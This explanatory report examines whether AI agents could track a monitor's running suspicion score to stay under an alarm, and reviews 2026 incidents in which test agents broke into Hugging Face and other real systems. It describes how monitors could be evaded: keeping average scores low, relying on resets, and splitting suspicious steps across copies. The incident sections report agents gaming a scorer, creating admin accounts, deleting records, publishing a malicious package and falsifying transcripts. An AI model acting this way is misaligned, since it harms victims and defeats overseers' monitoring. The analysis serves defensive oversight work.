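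*RPRA* (Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model can predict, before answering a question, what grade another model will give its answer. The aim was to let small models pass hard questions to larger ones. The study used 11 open models, with 0.9 billion to 120 billion parameters, and five sets of questions, from medical diagnosis to competition maths. A judge model graded each answer "great", "ok" or "bad".

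Small models usually predicted the grades their own answers would get no better than random guessing, and sometimes worse. Models trained to reason before answering often did better, but their accuracy varied widely between question sets. Fine-tuning (extra training on examples) raised the accuracy of one 1-billion-parameter model by an average of 52 percentage points, but didn't help a 0.9-billion-parameter model. Telling a model its most common grade on each question set also helped many of the small models. Some of these gains may come from learning the usual grade rather than recognising bad answers, whereas an agent trying to avoid an alarm would need to know which of its actions score unusually high for suspicion. The grades measured the quality of single answers, not suspicion.

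A model's judgement of its own actions can also be biased. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the same actions both in a fresh conversation and as something the model itself had just done. The models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own, especially when they had actually produced it.

The model's AUROC for telling working code patches from broken ones fell from 0.99 in a fresh conversation to 0.89 when it rated its patch in the same response that produced it. In a simulation with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation but 0 when the leak was its own. Large shifts in the opposite direction were 5 to 10 times less common. More reasoning did not consistently reduce this bias. If an agent used its own ratings to estimate its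 monitor's scores, it would probably underestimate them.

To know whether an alarm will fire, an agent also has to judge how a whole run will turn out. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar ability on 100 programming tasks. One agent wrote a patch, and a second agent using the same model estimated the chance that the patch was correct.

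| Model | Average estimate | Patches that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Favouritism doesn't fully explain these errors, since Gemini rated GPT's patches higher than its own. Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each run. Confidence usually fell during a run, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones.

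Training can improve such estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded agents for accurately estimating their chances of success at each step. A weak agent's confidence became a reliable early signal of the outcome in several environments and under different training methods.

### Knowing the benign baseline

An agent that wants its actions to look honest has to know what it would do if it were honest. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) asked models simple questions about what they would do, such as whether their answer to a given prompt would be an even number. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Training on 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new question sets from 32.6% to 49.4%.

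The trained models had some inside knowledge of their own behaviour. Llama 70B predicted its own answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o had trained on the same number of Llama's answers. But the models did poorly when the prediction required reasoning about a long output, such as a story, and an agent's run is longer still. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues, without measuring it, that there is little reason to expect models to predict their own behaviour as agents, because their training text contains few records of that behaviour and later training hardly rewards the skill.

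Other researchers doubt that models have any inside knowledge of themselves unless they are trained to introspect. Philosophers call this "privileged access", a way of knowing one's own mental states that nobody else has (*In-Context Neurofeedback*, 2026). Song (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. A model's stated judgements predicted its own word probabilities no better than they predicted those of another model with nearly the same knowledge.

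The payments agent might not need privileged access to learn its benign baseline. If it could read the records of past jobs, it could count permission changes as an engineer would. Some monitors, however, read a model's activations, and an agent would need to know something about its own internal activity to predict their scores.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect changes to their own internal activity. Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, while a model was running, then asked whether the model detected an injected thought. The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, even when the pattern was added at the most effective place and strength. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".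 In another test, the models had only partial control over their internal activity. When told not to think about a word, they represented it less strongly than when told to think about it, but still more strongly than normal.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even this evidence is weaker than it seems. They added a condition that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt, without altering its activations. Four open models still often reported an injection, which suggests that they detected something unusual without identifying its source. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) adds that models that detect an injection often make up its content, most commonly guessing "apple" when wrong.

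Untrained performance may understate what models can learn. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which light fine-tuning let models detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and name 71.2% of concepts that were not in the training examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed.

### Keeping a tally over a long run

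*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest test of a running tally. Each model had a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right.

When the models had to answer without intermediate reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Errors also became more frequent as a run went on, partly because a model that had seen its own earlier mistakes was more likely to make new ones. Seeing earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reason before answering. In a test that presented all the words at once, GPT-5 could handle more than 2,100 steps before its chance of a perfect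 total fell below half, compared with 432 for the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet. If errors were equally likely at every step, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 3,000 steps.

The payments agent takes more than four working days to complete 2,100 actions, and it has to do its job at the same time as tracking suspicion, without being given the scores. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests a more realistic kind of work, long data analyses in which later questions depend on earlier results. Errors specific to long runs accounted for 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's. The most common of these errors was carrying a wrong intermediate result into later steps, ahead of forgetting earlier information. A mistaken suspicion tally would carry over in the same way.

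An agent with a shell could use a program to do the arithmetic. This would prevent addition errors but not errors in the predicted scores, and it would leave a record that the monitor could read.

### Acting at a chosen low rate

*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) notes that language models can often describe a probability distribution correctly but fail to sample from it. Even so, *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) found that some leading models could take a requested action at rates down to about 1 in 100,000. The action was harmless and the trials were separate, so the result doesn't show that an agent could keep to such a rate during a long job. But the payments agent's honest rate of permission changes is far higher, at 1 in 200. Of the four abilities, this one has the strongest evidence, and a company shouldn't assume that an agent lacks it.

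### How small errors build up

Suppose an alarm fires when its total reaches 5, and the agent tries to track the total by predicting each score. If it underestimates every score by 0.02, its estimate is too low by 5 after

5 / 0.02 = 250 steps

which is half a working day for the payments agent. If its errors instead average zero but vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard deviation of their sum after n steps is 0.2√n. This reaches 5 when

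n = (5 / 0.2)² = 625 steps

The second figure is only a typical time. In about a third of runs, the agent's estimate would be too low by at least 5 at some point in the first 625 steps. That share would reach half after nearly 1,400 steps.

Bias is a bigger problem than random error because halving the bias only doubles the time it takes to use up the margin, while halving the random error quadruples it. A bias of 0.02 is very small on a scale from 0 to 10. A bias of half a point would use up the margin in 10 steps, and Khullar and colleagues recorded individual shifts many times larger than that.

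An agent that already had a total of 4 would have a margin of only 1. The same bias would use up that margin in 50 steps, and the same random errors would use it up in about 25. An agent that knew its estimates were poor would therefore have to keep its total well below the threshold.

### Resets, lost memory and parallel copies

Tracking a CUSUM is easier than these figures suggest, because its total never falls below zero. When both the true total and the agent's estimate are at zero, earlier errors disappear. The figures of 250 and 625 steps apply only if the total stays above zero throughout. If it returned to zero every 20 steps, the bias would add up to only 0.4 between returns, and the random errors to about 0.9.

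A large enough bias can prevent this correction. Suppose the allowance is 3 and the agent expects its actions to score 2.8 on average, but the monitor gives them 3.3. The agent's estimate of its total stays near zero while the true total rises by 0.3 per step and reaches 5 after about 17 steps.

An agent can also lose its tally during a long run while the monitor keeps its own. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) notes that long jobs sometimes span several context windows or sessions, and that agents often fail to recover or update their record of what they have done. If the agent loses its tally, it knows only that the total is between 0 and 5.

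The reset limits this protection too. After enough honest work, the total is probably close to zero, whatever it was before, so the agent doesn't need to remember it. A second alarm that adds up a whole week's scores without a reset would not have this weakness, but it would need a higher threshold because honest variation would also build up in it.

Parallel copies make tracking harder if the company pools their scores. Suppose seven copies of the payments agent contribute to one total, with the threshold still at 5. Because they run on the same model, they may share the bias of 0.02. If so, their combined error reaches 5 after about 36 actions each, compared with 250 for a single copy. Each copy also sees only its own work. If honest scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the other six copies' scores make the total uncertain by about 5 after four actions each. The copies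 could tell one another what they had done, but that would give the monitor more to read. If each copy has its own alarm, the company loses this advantage, and copies that divide the suspicious steps among themselves each have less to track.

### Behaviour that needs no tally

All these difficulties apply to an agent that tries to track its total. An agent whose average score stays well below the allowance doesn't need to, because its total keeps returning to zero without any prediction or counting.

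Training could produce behaviour that avoids the alarm even if the agent doesn't represent its suspicion score or know that a monitor exists. Suppose an agent begins training with two equally common habits that both serve a harmful aim, and the monitor flags one in 50% of runs and the other in 5%. If each round of training keeps the habits in proportion to how often they go unflagged, the ratio of the less suspicious habit to the other grows by a factor of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, per round. After ten rounds, the less suspicious habit makes up 99.8% of the total. This is an argument about selection, not an experimental result, and real training is less tidy. Still, an agent that does poorly on tests of self-knowledge may behave in ways that avoid the alarm.

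The agent's average score has to be well below the allowance. In the earlier example with an allowance of 0.5, an honest agent with an average of zero set off an alarm about once every 930 actions. An agent with an average of 0.4 would set one off after about 60, because random variation alone brings the total to the threshold. The agent must also be able to achieve its aim through actions that rarely score high. If the monitor always scores the transfer of the customer table at 10, no habit learned in training can hide that step.

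A company that finds weak self-modelling in the models it has tested can't assume the next model will share that weakness, because further training can improve several of the abilities involved.

The payments company could test tracking without any misbehaviour by giving the agent the alarm's rules, assigning it honest work on a copy of the company's systems, and asking it every 50 actions to estimate its accumulated suspicion. Small errors would show that the agent can track the total, but large errors would be harder to interpret, because further training might reduce them and a dishonest agent could give wrong answers on purpose.

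## What incidents with AI agents show

Tracking a suspicion score is useful to an agent trying to stay below an alarm. The agents in the best-documented incidents of 2026 worked fast and left plenty of evidence, but people took days or months to notice them. These cases are therefore a better test of the assumptions about harm, delay and independence than of stealth.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

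Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, took credentials and private data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

In the test, called ExploitGym, a model has to exploit known software flaws. OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. No model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as each of the other tasks.

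OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Their written reasoning shows they were mainly looking for clues about how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score on tasks they couldn't solve.

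| Date (2026, UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on an internal server |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert fires, and responders trace it to the test but let the test continue |
| 5 July | After the server fails, responders find that agents have administrator access and take it offline |
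| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first secrets from Hugging Face |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face worker |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 19 July | An alert about other activity leads OpenAI to stop the test |
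| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |

*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The payments agent would need 35 working days to take that many actions.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials and found no tampering with public models or datasets. It could not undo the copying of private data. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models in six days of investigating the incident.

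### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its model, Claude, had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

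In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. This brought the total to seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic also noted in its September assessment that Claude had deleted records in one of the earlier incidents.

| Case | Date | Agents | What they did | Time to discovery | Could the victim reverse it? | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
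| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | About 700, in contact with one another | Took credentials, private data and source code | About two days for Hugging Face, nine for OpenAI | Damage to systems, yes. Copying, no | OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues, Hugging Face |
| Company with the same name as a fictional target | April 2026 or later | Four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied user data and credentials, and deleted records | Up to about three months | Deletion, only with a backup. Copying, no | Anthropic |
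| Malicious software package | April 2026 or later | One run of Claude Mythos 5 | Published a package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials | About an hour for the package, up to three months for its origin | Package, yes. Stolen data, no | Anthropic |
| Company found by scanning | April 2026 or later | One run of an internal model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Up to about three months | Credentials, yes. Any copied data, no | Anthropic |
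| Attack after a failed attempt to abort a task | January 2026 | One run of an early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems | About seven months | Not yet assessed in depth | Anthropic |

All four of Anthropic's cases involved accidental internet access, but a model can also overstep when the access is intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August. The institute had given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, with its safeguards off, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions, which the institute described as "sustained, potentially harmful activity" (quoted on the blog rud.is, 2026).

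### Whether harm came in one act

At Hugging Face, the harm built up through a series of irreversible acts. The first secrets leaked at 04:38 on 11 July, and the agents downloaded the source code about 44 hours later. Cutting off access within a day of the first leak would have prevented the source code download but not the loss of the first credentials. Average detection delay is therefore a useful measure for harm of this kind.

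But the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, which left little time to respond. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something, and gives them another 30 minutes to show that the flag is false before they must pause the work. At the average rate in Hugging Face's reconstruction, the agents would take about 160 actions in that hour.

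The malicious package is closer to a single harmful act. After Mythos 5 published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, the model had no control over who installed it. PyPI's security system removed the package after about an hour, which limited the damage much as a cap on the harm from any one action would. If installations had continued at the same rate for a day, the package would have run on about 360 systems.

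Publishing the package also took a lot of preparation. The model needed an email address to register, and most email providers required a phone number. It looked for a free number, tried to find money to pay for one, and then found a provider that didn't require one. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack. A monitor reading the run as it happened would have had plenty of evidence before the model took the irreversible step of publishing.

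The deletion of records by Opus 4.7 is the nearest of these cases to the database deletion in the earlier calculations.

### Warnings before the harm

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in and ended the detection delay, as usually defined. The on-call staff investigated, found the message board and advised that the test didn't need to stop. A more sensitive alarm would not have changed that decision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

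The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. The alert was for network scanning, which is unsurprising in a test of hacking ability, so normal activity in such a test resembles an attack. Judging the staff fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

Other evidence was much less ambiguous. Agents had no legitimate reason to create administrator accounts, yet on 20 July responders removed 22 that agents had created. A rule that flagged any administrator account created by an agent would have had almost no false alarms, so these agents were far outside any small stealth budget.

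OpenAI also failed to carry forward its suspicion of the agents after removing their access, much like an operator who resets a CUSUM after every repair. It rebuilt the server on 6 July and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI applied the monitor to an incident it already knew about and gives no false-alarm rate.

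Anthropic had the evidence in its records but did not review most of them. The company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Suppose a company reviews a random 1% of its runs without error. Its chance of catching at least one of seven bad runs is 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 7%, and it would do so only after the harm had occurred.

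Anthropic later tested newer monitors on its first three incidents. Its live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the classifier for its coding agent would have blocked two of the three. A monitor that read the model's reasoning after the run missed the malicious package because it used that reasoning to classify the whole environment as a simulation.

That miss is an example of semantic indistinguishability, since the log contained strong evidence that the systems were real. When Anthropic showed individual outputs from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier reasoning, the copies recognised real systems much more often. The payments company might therefore use two monitors and withhold the agent's reasoning from one of them.

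### One cause and many agents

Bounded compromise requires a fixed limit on the number of compromised agents, but at OpenAI that number depended on what the agents had read. The 700 attackers were at most about 3.5% of the tens of thousands of agents the company launched. But Wijk and colleagues found that among 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours, more than 90% quickly joined the attack.

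If the payments company had picked seven agents at random from all those launched to vote on whether an action was safe, the chance that most of the seven were attackers would have been about 1 in 20,000. The chance would have been at least 99.7% if it had picked them from the 533. Sharing a model did not by itself compromise every copy, which supports grouping agents by what they have read.

Using two models didn't prevent the spread either. An internal research model did most of the damage, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also used the board and took part in the attack. Both models came from OpenAI, so the case doesn't show whether another developer's model would have joined. On 19 July, agents running on a third model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access. A compromise could therefore pass to agents that had never exchanged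 messages with the original attackers.

Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. Umsonst and colleagues assume, in their game with random thresholds, that a detected attacker gains nothing. The agents' behavior undermines that assumption, because if the payments company suspended such an agent, the others would still have everything it had posted.

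Anthropic's agents never communicated, but their attacks on real systems shared a cause outside the model. The attacks involved four different models, all running in environments built by the same testing partner. Those environments were connected to the internet, and replacing one model with another would not have closed that connection.

Copies can also behave alike without communicating. In Anthropic's simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each did so in about 30%. If seven copies of the same model faced that situation separately, a majority would take the harmful action about 97% of the time for Mythos 5 and about 13% of the time for either of the newer models.

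### Who noticed

Hugging Face's discovery of the break-in is the closest of these cases to statistical detection. Its system used a language model to sort security signals, and a correlation between several signals revealed it. However, the system belonged to the victim, and it monitored servers rather than scoring the agents' actions.

OpenAI's own alert on 19 July concerned unusual activity in its internal systems. Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. The next day, they connected the activity to Hugging Face and reported some stolen credentials. They then learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in.

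Anthropic found its first three incidents because a competitor had disclosed one. The two affected organisations it could reach had noticed nothing. PyPI's system had caught the package, but nobody traced it to Anthropic. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic found the fourth incident in August while collecting transcripts for METR.

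It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A reviewer that wrongly escalated 1 in 10,000 of them would produce 920 false cases. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring but limited evidence, since a search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

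### Limits of the case reports

Incidents become known only when someone discovers them, and hurried agents are easier to discover. Suppose half of misbehaving agents are hurried and half are patient, and companies discover 90% of the hurried ones but only 5% of the patient ones. About 95% of known cases would then involve hurried agents, and there would be about a three-in-four chance that a set of five known cases included no patient agent. The table is therefore weak evidence that patient agents don't exist, even though it lists none.

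None of these agents tried to keep its activity below the level that would trigger an alarm. At OpenAI, activity on the message board peaked on 11 July, when about 60% of it concerned the attack. Those agents did try to hide their cheating, but they were hiding it from the automated scorer. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its cases and judged that each model was pursuing its assigned task throughout. The incidents therefore can't be used to estimate how much harm an agent could do within a stealth budget.

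These incidents don't give a reliable rate of misbehaviour either. Anthropic found six bad runs in its first search, about 1 in 23,500, and seven in its wider search, about 1 in 69 million. The difference comes almost entirely from which runs the company counted. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results, but there is no total number of runs to compare that count with.

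The missing safeguards also make it hard to apply these cases to ordinary use. In preliminary experiments after the break-in, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could cut the rate at which a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. The payments company would need to measure the rate for its own agent, with its actual tools and permissions.

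The records of the incidents are imperfect. OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation, which did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the company's response. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though they say these agents are often unreliable.

At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts also contained false entries created by the agents. Wijk and colleagues found only small tests of this kind but could not rule out having missed larger falsifications. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive, whereas Wijk and colleagues report altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different records. Which records agents can alter matters for the ceiling that Bai and colleagues proved, because they assumed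 that the attacker cannot rewrite the detector's input.
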